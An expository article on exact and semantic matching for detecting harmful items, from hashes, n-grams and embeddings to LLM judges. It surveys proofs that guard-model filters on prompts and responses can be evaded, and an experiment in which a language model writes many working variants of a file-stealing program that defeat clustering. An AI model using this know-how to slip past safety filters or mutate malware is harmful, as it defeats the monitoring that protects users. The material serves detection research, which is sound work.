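# Exact matching and semantic matching in detecting harmful model outputs

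## How exact and semantic detectors work

Antivirus programs, filters for AI training data and the safety filters around chatbots often have to find known harmful items among many new ones. Exact matching flags a new item if its text, a fixed part of it or a short code computed from it equals an entry on a list. Semantic matching flags an item if it means or does the same as a known harmful item, whatever its wording. If somebody rewrites a harmful item without changing its meaning or behaviour, exact matching can miss the new version, which semantic matching is meant to catch. People used to do this rewriting themselves, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can do it in seconds and make a new version for every use.

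Malicious code is the oldest case, and benchmark questions are a less obvious one. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to score language models. A leaked question harms the measurement, because a model that trained on the test gets an inflated score. Language models now write part of the training data for other models, so a leaked question may already be reworded when it enters that data.

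A jailbreak prompt gets a model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse. It is an input to the model under attack, but another model may well have written it, in which case it is also a harmful output. As a defence, a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, can check both prompts and responses.

### A list, a comparison and a threshold

Exact and semantic detectors compare a new item with a reference list of known items and raise a flag if the result reaches a threshold. Much of the vocabulary comes from digital forensics. Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues (2014) set it out in *Approximate Matching*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Looking for identical files gives a yes or a no, 1 or 0. Approximate matching gives a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of features two items share,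 so someone has to decide which score is high enough to raise a flag. A feature is the smallest unit that the method compares, such as a byte, a word or a run of words, and two features either match or do not.

Raising a detector's threshold makes it miss more harmful items (false negatives) but flag fewer harmless ones (false positives), and lowering it does the reverse. A better way of comparing items can reduce both kinds of error at once, which is why semantic methods are attractive.

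*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a pair of questions that shows how exact and semantic matching differ. One is from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic problems, and the other is a reworded version of it. The original opens "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." Janet eats three of the eggs, bakes with four, and sells the rest for two dollars each, and the question asks how much she makes daily. The reworded version opens "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." It changes "eats three for breakfast" to "consumes three of them for her morning meal" and rewords the rest in the same way. Any reader can see that the two questions are the same, and the answer to both is 18 dollars.

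### What counts as the same item

"Means or does the same" is vague, and each field has had to make it more precise.

For code, the standard is that two programs have the same effects when they run. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026), a paper on a malware detector, states this as a condition on traces. A trace is the sequence of observable events in one run of a program, such as writes to memory and system calls (requests to the operating system). A rewrite preserves a program if, for every trace of the original, the rewrite has a trace with the same sequence of effective changes. The paper gives two short listings that differ on almost every line but leave the same values in the same places. No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the condition holds.

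For test questions, the standard is the same task. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They sort pairs into grades:

- *exact*: the training item restates the test question almost word for word;
- *equivalent*: it states the same task in different words;
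- *subset*: the test question is a special case of the training item;
- *superset*: the training item covers only part of the test question;
- *related*: the two share a technique, but the training item does not cover the test question.

The first three grades count as duplicates and a superset does not, so the order of the pair matters. One of their subset pairs is far from a paraphrase. The test question is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training item is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. They share little wording, but if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second.

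Yang and colleagues found two GSM8K problems about family ages, one in the test set and one in the training set, with the same structure but different names and numbers. They left open whether such a pair counts as contamination (test material in training data). It seems to count under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, since a model that has learned the method for one problem can solve the other.

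Two prompts can be considered the same by two standards, which people often confuse. They can ask for the same forbidden thing in different words, or they can use the same attack, for example the same fictional frame, to disguise different requests. Reference lists of forbidden requests and of known disguises will catch different prompts. A detector's false negatives therefore depend on which standard its builder had in mind, even before anyone rewrites a prompt.

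### Hashes and signatures

The strictest comparison uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. According to the definitions in NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, it should be computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. In practice, then, two files with the same hash are identical. Matching needs no threshold, and false positives are rare unless somebody has put a harmless file on the list. It is also fast because, as Breitinger and colleagues note, looking up a fixed-length hash in a suitable table takes the same time however long the list is.

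The two ducks questions have different hashes, and so would two copies of the original that differed by one comma. The hashes don't show that the texts are close. In the manual for ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, *File hash signatures* warns that a hash "will stop matching as soon as a single byte changes". The change doesn't have to come from an attacker. Karbab points out that a new compiler version or a different optimisation setting is enough to change the hash of an ordinary library function.

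Normalising an item before hashing it, for instance by putting all letters in lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, lets an exact detector tolerate small changes. ClamAV preprocesses text and HTML files before it compares them, so its manual tells users to hash the preprocessed version if they want a match. It can also hash a single section of a Windows program, so that changes elsewhere in the file don't prevent a match. Normalising can remove a difference in punctuation, such as an added comma, but two sentences will still have different hashes if one says "lay" and the other says "produce".

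A signature only has to match part of an item. In ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format*, it is a fragment of the malware's body, written in hexadecimal, which the scanner searches for in new files. Wildcards can stand for any single byte, a gap of limited length or a gap of any length, and an analyst can list alternatives for one position. This makes signatures more flexible than the word "exact" suggests. For example, a signature for the ducks question that consists of "Janet's ducks", a gap, "16 eggs", another gap and "$2 per" matches both the original and the reworded version.

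It works because the rewording kept those fragments. A version about Maria's hens would not match. The analyst who writes a signature must guess, before seeing the rewrite, which parts of an item will stay the same. Using fewer and shorter fragments could catch more rewrites, but it would also match unrelated text. For example, "16 eggs" alone would match many recipes.

### Shared runs of words

N-gram overlap removes the need to choose a fragment. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word pieces that language models process). The detector flags two texts if they share any n-gram. AI developers use the method mostly for decontamination, which means removing, or at least counting, copies of test questions in training data.

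Developers use different run lengths. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists 8 words for OpenAI's GPT-2, 13 words for GPT-3, 50 characters for GPT-4, 10 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 10 words for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder. For PaLM, Google counted a question as contaminated only if at least 70% of its 8-word runs appeared in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published reports on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which used a run of 20, and DeepSeek-R1, which used a run of 10. All the methods named in those reports compared text, except that the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a semantic check without giving details.

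The two ducks questions share at most four words in a row, in "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", so 8-word and 10-word checks both miss the pair. GPT-4's rule, which requires a 50-character match, also misses it because the longest shared stretch is about 25 characters, including spaces. Such misses are typical. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a 10-gram check caught none of the reworded questions.

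If n were set to four, the check would catch the ducks, but it would also flag harmless web pages that mention what someone bought at the farmers' market.

False positives also occur at the usual n-gram lengths. Yang and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from algebra to professional psychology. Two questions from group theory, a branch of algebra, each present a pair of statements and ask which are true. The first begins with the statement that every group of order p² is Abelian, for prime p, and the second is about groups of order 42. Knowing the answer to one does not supply the answer to the other, but both end with the same list of options: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False", "False, True". This shared run is 12 words long with the option letters A to D and 8 without them. A 10-gram check that keeps the letters flags the pair,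 and an 8-gram check flags it either way.

The same 10-gram rule therefore misses a reworded copy and flags an unrelated question. No other value of n gets both pairs right, because any n small enough to catch the reworded copy also flags the unrelated question. A developer can remove this false alarm by stripping the answer options before comparing, but the 10-gram rule would still miss the reworded copy.

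### Scores for near-duplicates

The next family of methods measures how much two items share overall, instead of looking for one long run. In malware analysis the common form is fuzzy hashing. As Breitinger and colleagues describe it, the software condenses each file into a digest of its features, then compares two digests to produce a score. Changing one byte of a file changes an ordinary hash completely but a fuzzy hash only a little. The method works on raw bytes and assumes that things people find similar also have similar bytes, which Breitinger and colleagues warn is not always true.

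For text, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity. Let A and B be the sets of features in two texts, for example all their three-word runs. Then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where the numerator counts the features that occur in both texts and the denominator counts those that occur in at least one. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0.

The ducks questions share 24 of 55 distinct words, so J is 0.44, though any two short texts about selling eggs would share a good part of that overlap. They share only 5 of 95 distinct three-word runs, which lowers J to 0.05. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports using five-word runs and a threshold of 0.8. With five-word runs, J is zero for the ducks questions because their longest shared run is four words.

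Comparing every pair in a large collection would take too long, so a technique called MinHash estimates J from a short list of numbers per document. A hash function gives every possible run of words an effectively random number, and MinHash records the smallest number that occurs in each text. The numbers recorded for A and B are equal when the run with the smallest number in the combined set belongs to both texts. The chance of that is the number of shared runs divided by the number of all runs in the combined set, which is J. MinHash repeats this with many hash functions, and the fraction that give equal numbers for A and B is the estimate of J.

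*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a paper on a collection of Somali web text, uses 64 hash functions, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.06 when J is 0.5. The software splits the 64 numbers into 16 bands of 4 and compares two documents in full only if they agree on at least one whole band. The probability of a full comparison is 1 − (1 − J⁴)¹⁶. This is close to 1 when J is 0.8, but only about 1 in 8,000 for the ducks questions, where J is 0.05.

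Word overlap can also be high when the meaning has changed. If the original question has 17 eggs instead of 16 and is otherwise the same, it shares 45 of 51 three-word runs with the original. That gives a J of 0.88, although the answer changes from 18 dollars to 20. A threshold of 0.8 would accept this version as a duplicate and reject the faithful paraphrase. Whether accepting it is a mistake depends on whether questions that differ only in their numbers should count as duplicates, which is unsettled. The same effect can be more serious with files. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a remote-login server with a backdoor added, which closely resembles the ordinary server, so they think approximate matching is much less useful for lists of approved files than for lists of bad ones.

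Jaccard similarity also works poorly when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose a web page with 2,000 distinct three-word runs contains the original ducks question word for word. The question has 48 distinct runs, so J cannot exceed 48/2,000, or 0.024. Breitinger and colleagues would call this a query about containment, meaning whether the small item is inside the large one, whereas Jaccard similarity measures resemblance between items of similar size. N-gram overlap does not have this problem.

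*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check on runs of seven characters, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.95 for comparisons between training samples. The report states that the check "does not assess semantic similarity" and lists paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents as cases that can score low.

### Embeddings

With embeddings the comparison moves from form towards meaning. A neural network turns each item into a list of numbers, its embedding, after training that gives items with similar meaning similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

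cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

A good embedding model will place the two duck questions close together even if they share no words, since both are about Janet, her eggs and her income. It will also place other questions about eggs and income nearby, so the threshold has to separate these from real matches. Ravaut and colleagues cite a training set whose makers removed every test question with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any training item. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for two embedding models on MMLU. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, they used 0.6 for one of those two models and 0.9 for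 a third.

The right threshold varies by subject, even within a single benchmark. On MMLU, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 may suit abstract algebra but makes reworded sociology questions hard to identify, while 0.4 produces many false positives in algebra. Spiesberger and colleagues found that almost no pairs of programming questions with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. Even above 0.8, only 60% to 85% of pairs were duplicates.

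The same approach works on programs. Karbab's system splits a program into its functions, turns each into an embedding and looks up its nearest neighbours in a database of functions from known malware and harmless software. It has one threshold for calling a function suspicious and another for the share of suspicious functions that marks the whole file as malicious. Karbab acknowledges a problem that hashing doesn't have. A malicious program may contain its own encryption routine that does much the same thing as one in a standard library, but uses it for a different purpose. Because the system filters out library functions to reduce false alarms, it could discard the malicious routine too.

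### Language models as judges

A language model can also read both items and answer a question about them. In the method that Yang and colleagues propose, an embedding search first finds the few training items closest to each test question. A strong model (they used GPT-4) then answers True or False to whether each item is a rewording of the question. The search limits how many items the model must judge. Spiesberger and colleagues reported having to consider about 350 million texts per test question, far too many to give to a judge one at a time. Computing the embeddings for their 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end processors. Any duplicate that the search misses never reaches the judge, so it remains a false negative.

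A capable judge should accept the ducks pair, because it can follow the story and work out the sum. It should reject the group-theory pair, because it can distinguish the statements from the list of options. The wording of the instructions, rather than a numerical threshold, determines what counts as a match. A judge asked "is this a rewording?" accepts fewer pairs than one asked "would this help to solve the test question?"

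Judges also make mistakes, and Spiesberger and colleagues measured some of them by labelling 190 pairs by hand. Their judge, a Gemini 3 Flash model, recognised at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled exact or equivalent, and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It had more trouble with subsets, missing 30.4% of them among competitive programming problems and 16.5% among simpler ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since a special case takes more thought to recognise than a paraphrase. No comparison of text could do nearly as well on the same material, but the sample was small, covered only programming questions, and included no items rewritten to mislead the judge, as someone attacking a safety filter would do.

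A judge can also decide whether a single item is harmful, as a guard model does. Instead of a reference list, the guard model uses a written policy or the labelled examples it was trained on, and it has to generalise from these to prompts that nobody has listed. It can therefore catch a new attack, but a wrong verdict is harder to trace because no single list entry produced it.

### Watching what an item does

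The last type of detector examines an item's effects rather than its form. Analysts run a suspect program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and record the files it changes, the system calls it makes and the addresses it contacts. This is the closest practical approach to the trace condition, because a rewrite that preserves the harmful behaviour must carry out that behaviour at some point, however different its code looks. The sandbox records only what happens during the few minutes of the run, though, so a program that stays inactive for that time leaves nothing to compare.

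When a model's training data is secret, researchers can look for signs in its behaviour that it trained on benchmark questions. Ravaut and colleagues review several methods. One compares the model's scores on tests published before and after its training data ends; a sharp drop on the newer tests suggests that the older ones had leaked. Another gives the model the first part of a test question and checks whether it completes the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on a reworded version will not complete the original. Although this method observes behaviour, it still compares strings, so it would miss a model that had seen only the paraphrase about Janet's morning meal.

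For jailbreaks, the behaviour to detect is the model's response. Even if a prompt is disguised to get past a filter, the answer may not be, and an answer that supplies the forbidden instructions is harmful whichever prompt produced it. A filter on responses can therefore catch an attack whose prompt does not resemble any listed prompt, as long as it recognises that the answer is harmful.

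## What theory says about the limits of each

Exact matching by hash gives almost no false alarms. Suppose a hash function produces 256-bit codes that behave like random numbers, and a scanner compares a trillion harmless files with a list of a billion harmful ones. That makes about 2⁷⁰ pairs, each with a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching by accident, so the expected number of false alarms is about 2⁻¹⁸⁶, or 10⁻⁵⁶.

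Someone could also try to cause a false alarm on purpose by making a harmless file with the same hash as a harmful one. A collision-resistant hash function prevents this because finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. Collision resistance is an assumption about how hard that computation is, and nobody has proved it for any hash function.

Because exact matching is this precise, it misses a harmful item if the item's form changes at all. To avoid misses, a list would have to contain every version of every harmful item.

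### Why a list is never complete

Suppose a text has ten places where a writer can choose among five wordings without changing the meaning, as with "lay" and "produce" in the ducks question. If the choices are independent, the text has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions. A list of 1,000 versions would catch a randomly picked one about once in 9,766 tries.

A computer could store the hashes of all these versions in about 312 megabytes, at 32 bytes per hash. But each additional place where a word could change multiplies the number of versions by five, so a text with twenty such places has about 95 trillion versions, whose hashes would fill 3,000 terabytes. Most paragraphs have more than twenty such places, and a writer can also reorder or merge sentences.

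Normalising the text helps more than lengthening the list. If software replaces all five wordings at a place with one standard wording before hashing, that place no longer multiplies the number of versions to list. Doing this at seven of the ten places leaves 5³ = 125 versions. But the software can only replace wordings it has been given in advance, so a sixth wording at any of those seven places still causes a miss.

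A program can have any number of versions. Cohen (1987) pointed out in *Computer Viruses* that a virus can contain any amount of code that doesn't affect what it does. A semantic detector doesn't need an entry for each version, but it has to determine what a program does, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

### Why no detector is right about every program

The general result is Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

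No detector can always tell whether a program will ever print a certain message. Take any calculation that prints nothing, and write a program that carries it out and then prints the message. The program prints the message only if the calculation finishes, so a detector that was always right could also tell whether any calculation will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it.

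Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply Rice's theorem to language models that write code. The theorem implies that no filter can correctly enforce a rule about what code does for every possible program. They concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. With finite memory, a detector could in principle run a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.

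Cohen's argument is specifically about viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of themselves, possibly an altered one. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a detector D stops on every program and correctly returns either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Somebody could then write a program C that runs D on C itself. C infects other programs if D returns "not a virus", and does nothing if D returns "virus".
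3. If D returns "virus", C infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D returns "not a virus", C infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
5. D is wrong in both cases, so no such detector exists.

Cohen used the same idea to show that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, a question closer to semantic matching. If one could, someone could write two programs that both run it on the pair, then act differently if it returns "equivalent" and identically if it returns "different". The procedure would be wrong either way. A semantic detector for code therefore can't be perfect even when it has the known item to compare with.

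A detector that watches a program run still needs a rule for which uses of operating system services are harmful, because the services a virus requests have legitimate uses in other programs. Cohen noted that a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable code) fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

Cohen's proof uses a different program C for each detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes a single virus that no algorithm detects perfectly. The paper defines a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. This virus has so many forms that, for every possible detector, there is a program that belongs to that set exactly when the detector fails to flag it. Even an analyst who has a copy of the virus and understands it completely can't write a detector for it that makes no errors.

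Those errors could all be false positives. A detector could flag everything that resembles the virus and be wrong only about some odd programs that contain its code but never spread. Chess and White doubt that any user would object to such false positives. They think it may well be possible to detect their virus accurately enough for all practical purposes, and that their result has little immediate effect on real antivirus work. But their result refutes the belief that a sample of a virus is always enough to build a detector with no false positives.

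### Guarantees against a stated class of rewrites

If perfection is impossible, a detector's builder can still try to prove that it handles certain kinds of rewriting. Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2007), in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, give definitions for this. Let M be a known malicious program, P the program under inspection and O an obfuscation, meaning a transformation that changes a program's code but keeps its malicious behaviour. Renaming variables is a simple example. For a given O:

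- a detector is *complete* if it flags P whenever P contains O(M), so it has no false negatives;
- a detector is *sound* if P contains O(M) whenever the detector flags it, so it has no false positives.

Their proofs compare the traces of the two programs. P contains M if some part of P has the same effects on variables and memory as M. They handle an obfuscation by normalising behaviour instead of text, which means discarding the details that the obfuscation changes before comparing the traces.

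The 2008 journal version of the paper compares three types of detector by these definitions. Standard signature matching is generally sound but not complete. A detector by Christodorescu and others, which analyses the meaning of code, is complete for a number of common obfuscations. A third, based on a technique called model checking, is generally sound but complete for only some of those obfuscations.

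These results hold only for named transformations and make a further assumption, so they don't contradict Rice or Cohen. Many detectors first need a map of the order in which a program's instructions can run. Dalla Preda and colleagues assume that a perfect "oracle" supplies these maps, although they acknowledge that even translating a program file back into readable instructions can be difficult. A detector proved complete under this assumption could therefore still miss malware if its map were wrong.

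A completeness proof in effect replaces a list of items with a list of transformations, which is far shorter and covers versions that nobody has seen. But a language model that rewrites a program isn't limited to those transformations. It can choose a different algorithm for the same job, and the proof no longer applies if the list omits that kind of change.

### Filters for language

Sentence meaning has no agreed formal definition, so theorems about harmful text need more assumptions than theorems about programs. Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that sorts a model's outputs, up to some maximum length, into permissible and impermissible. Their two main assumptions are that the model can apply any text transformation a user describes, and that an impermissible text stays impermissible after a reversible transformation, as long as the recipient knows how to reverse it.

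One theorem is that if the user may know a transformation that the filter does not, the filter must either permit every output or forbid every output. This is because the filter cannot determine from the text alone whether a harmless-looking output is a transformed version of a harmful one.

The theorem is valid, but I think most of its force comes from the second assumption.

Under the theorem, a text is impermissible if some possible recipient could turn it into something harmful. A real filter can instead judge how likely that is, and a plain answer about duck eggs is very unlikely to be a disguised weapon recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that existing models may not satisfy the first assumption because they often make arithmetic mistakes, though tools such as code interpreters could make up for this. A paraphrase is an easier case than those the theorem covers, because any reader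 can still see what it means.

The paper also considers exact rules. Software can always check whether a text contains a given pattern, but a text that passes may still be harmful. The safe variant of exact matching allows only outputs on a list approved in advance, instead of blocking those on a list of bad ones, but this makes the model much less useful.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask how much computation a filter needs. Their filters can query the model during training but can't inspect its internal workings. They prove four main results about detection, each of which depends on an assumption from cryptography:

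| Theorem | What the filter checks | Which filters fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts | Those that run significantly faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| 2 | Prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
| 3 | Prompts, when the model has a public key | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
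| 4 | Responses | All efficient ones, even some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors in parallel. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a secret key can read. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, the usual theoretical standard for efficiency.

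The first three theorems show that some model exists for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from innocent ones, but not that any model in use is like this. Theorems 2 and 3 require a model that cooperates with the attacker, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct for Theorem 1 may behave in a "contrived" way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had looked artificial. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, but it doesn't show how often ordinary filters fail.

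Theorem 1 describes a realistic imbalance. A guard model is usually smaller than the model it protects and takes less compute to run, since otherwise the developer could use the guard model for everything. The protected model can therefore understand some prompts that its guard cannot, because working out their meaning takes more computation than the guard can do.

Theorem 4 matters mainly when harm is hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan with hidden consequences. Its proof constructs a standard of harm along with the model, and neither the filter nor the model has direct access to that standard. Ball and colleagues note that filtering responses is trivial if harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters much less for a response that openly gives forbidden instructions.

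### The assumptions after autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which many results about hard problems had relied. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time for n variables and some fixed c above zero. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n log log n / √log n.

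None of the theorems above depends on this hypothesis. The new running time is still far above polynomial, so a polynomial-time filter can't use the algorithm to break a one-way function. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives no new results for some other well-known hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too large.

A proof that P = NP would be much more serious. It would mean that whenever an efficient algorithm can check a solution, an efficient algorithm can also find one. One-way functions could not exist, and all four assumptions in the table would fail, along with collision resistance. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, and he expects that P and NP are different.

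It is less clear how secure time-lock puzzles are. Ball and colleagues mainly use a puzzle based on RSA numbers, which are products of two large primes. They also mention puzzles based on learning with errors, a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the RSA puzzle is affected. They said the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

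Separately, Anthropic has published work on lattices, including an algorithm that, according to Ben-Sasson (2026) in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, could in theory solve some of the puzzles that cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. This makes lattices a less certain basis for time-lock puzzles than they were in 2025, but doesn't rule them out. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, warns that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break the products built on it. The filter theorems, however, rest on the assumption itself, so a purely theoretical advance could undermine them even if every product stayed secure.

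Theorem 2 is the safest of the four because it requires only that some one-way function exists. Theorems 1 and 4 require that at least one suitable time-lock puzzle remains secure. The results of Rice, Cohen, and Chess and White don't assume that any computation is hard, so the events of 2026 don't affect them.

### Typical rewrites and rare harmful items

All these impossibility results are about worst cases. A detector is imperfect in Cohen's sense whether it is wrong about one program in a billion or half of them. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that researchers should aim for methods that work well in practice.

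Predicting how many rewrites a detector will miss requires knowing which rewrites people and models produce. Guarantees about the number of misses are statistical, like that of the Conformal Blocklist, a detector for jailbreak prompts. They weaken if an attacker keeps trying, so a low average miss rate gives little protection. If a detector misses 1% of rewrites and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 rewrites is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

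False positives matter just as much when harmful items are rare. Suppose a service receives a million harmless items and 100 harmful ones, and its semantic detector has a false positive rate of 1%. The detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100 harmful items, only about one alarm in 101 will be correct. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to check them all. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%.

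A hash list that catches only 20 of the 100 harmful items would miss far more, but practically all of its alarms would be correct, so the service could block the flagged items without a human check. Dalla Preda and colleagues attribute the widespread use of signatures to their low false positive rate and ease of use.

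## Experiments with rewritten malicious code

Malware authors were changing their programs to avoid matching known signatures long before language models existed. Polymorphic viruses encrypted the same code under a new key for each copy, and metamorphic viruses rewrote their own instructions. Both needed a mutation engine written by a person, so they could vary only in the ways that person had programmed.

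A language model can rewrite a program in ways that nobody programmed. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to produce such versions. They measured how much the versions differ from each other and whether clustering software and signatures can still group them.

### Two hundred versions of one program

The program steals files. One module searches folders for files of a certain type, a second encrypts them, a third sends them to a server, and a main script runs the three in order. All four are written in Lua, a small scripting language. Lua scripts can run without being compiled, so a scanner reads exactly the text the model wrote.

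Hortea and colleagues had the model write this program 200 times. For the 100 "plain" versions, it received only a description of what each part had to do. For the 100 "instructed" versions, it also received a summary of earlier versions and an instruction to write something different.

A version counted only if it worked. A second copy of the model wrote tests for the three modules, such as one checking that a file survived encryption and decryption unchanged. A fixed script then ran the whole program in isolation on fake files and compared what arrived at a mock server byte for byte with the originals. These tests can't prove that two versions are equivalent, but they remove most versions that look different only because they are broken.

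Another experiment, with seven small models, shows why this matters. The models had between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters and were asked to write only the file search module. Five never succeeded, and the largest succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts. Its modules differed more from each other than Claude's did on both measures, but Hortea and colleagues found that this came from faults such as stray text and calls to functions that don't exist. They conclude that current open-weight models (models that anyone can download) can't do this kind of rewriting reliably, but the experiment included none above 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't support such a broad conclusion.

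### Measuring the differences

The first measure, tree edit distance, compares the structure of two programs. A parser turns each program into a tree in which each operation is a node and its operands are the nodes below it. The distance is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into the other, divided by the number of nodes in the larger tree.

Janet's daily income from her eggs gives a small example. A programmer could write it as

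income = (eggs − 7) × 2

or as

income = eggs × 2 − 14

Both lines give 18 dollars for 16 eggs, and they agree for any other number of eggs. Each has a tree of seven nodes: the equals sign, "income", "eggs", two operators and two numbers. The trees have the same shape, but the operators are swapped and both numbers differ, so four labels must change. The distance is 4/7, or 0.57, although the two lines do the same thing.

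The second measure is the distance between embeddings, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Hortea and colleagues used UniXcoder, an embedding model for code. They removed comments and blank lines before taking either measurement. The table gives the average distance between two versions of the same part.

| Part | Tree distance, plain | Tree distance, instructed | Embedding distance, plain | Embedding distance, instructed |
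|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encryption | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Main script | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

The plain versions of the three modules already differ a good deal in structure. In the file search module, for example, 60 of the 100 versions used a function that calls itself for each subfolder, and 40 kept a list of folders still to visit. The model also kept producing new variations. Over the hundred runs, the average distance between a new search module and all the earlier ones fell only from 0.40 to 0.34.

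Telling the model to write different code had little effect on the average structure of the modules, but it did remove near-copies. The two most similar encryption modules written with this instruction were still 0.26 apart. Only the main script changed a lot on average. Without the instruction, versions of that script were almost the same each time, perhaps because joining three finished modules leaves few choices.

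UniXcoder embedding distances stayed small throughout. For two of the modules, they fell when the model had instructions to vary its code, even though the code varied more in form. In the sending module, for instance, most versions written with these instructions encoded data and split it into pieces in the same way.

### What the clusters show

Malware analysts cluster new samples into families so that they don't have to study each one separately. Hortea and colleagues used a common clustering algorithm called DBSCAN. It finds programs with at least two others within a chosen radius, joins neighbouring groups of this kind into clusters, and labels everything outside the clusters as noise.

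DBSCAN with tree edit distance classified as noise 93% of the instructed file search modules, 88% of the encryption modules and 90% of the main scripts. Hortea and colleagues conclude that clustering tools can't recover stable families from such code.

These percentages overstate the effect of the instruction to differ. DBSCAN also labelled 91% of the file search modules as noise when they were written without the instruction. With the instruction, noise fell from 81% to 2% for the sending module. It rose from 0% to 90% for the main script, which is the only clear case of the instruction breaking up a family.

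The percentages also depend heavily on the radius. For each set of programs, Hortea and colleagues tried radii from 0.05 to 0.90 and kept the one that gave the best-separated clusters. For the instructed search modules this was 0.125, about a third of the average distance between two of them, so most had too few neighbours to join a cluster. For the instructed sending modules it was 0.35, more than the average distance between them, and nearly all of them joined a cluster. A radius of 0.4 would probably have put most of the search modules into one cluster too.

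A real tool couldn't simply use a large radius, because harmless programs might fall inside it. The experiment included no harmless programs, so it can't show which radius would be too large. The high noise figures are good evidence that the versions don't form tight subgroups, but weaker evidence that a tool couldn't tell they belong together.

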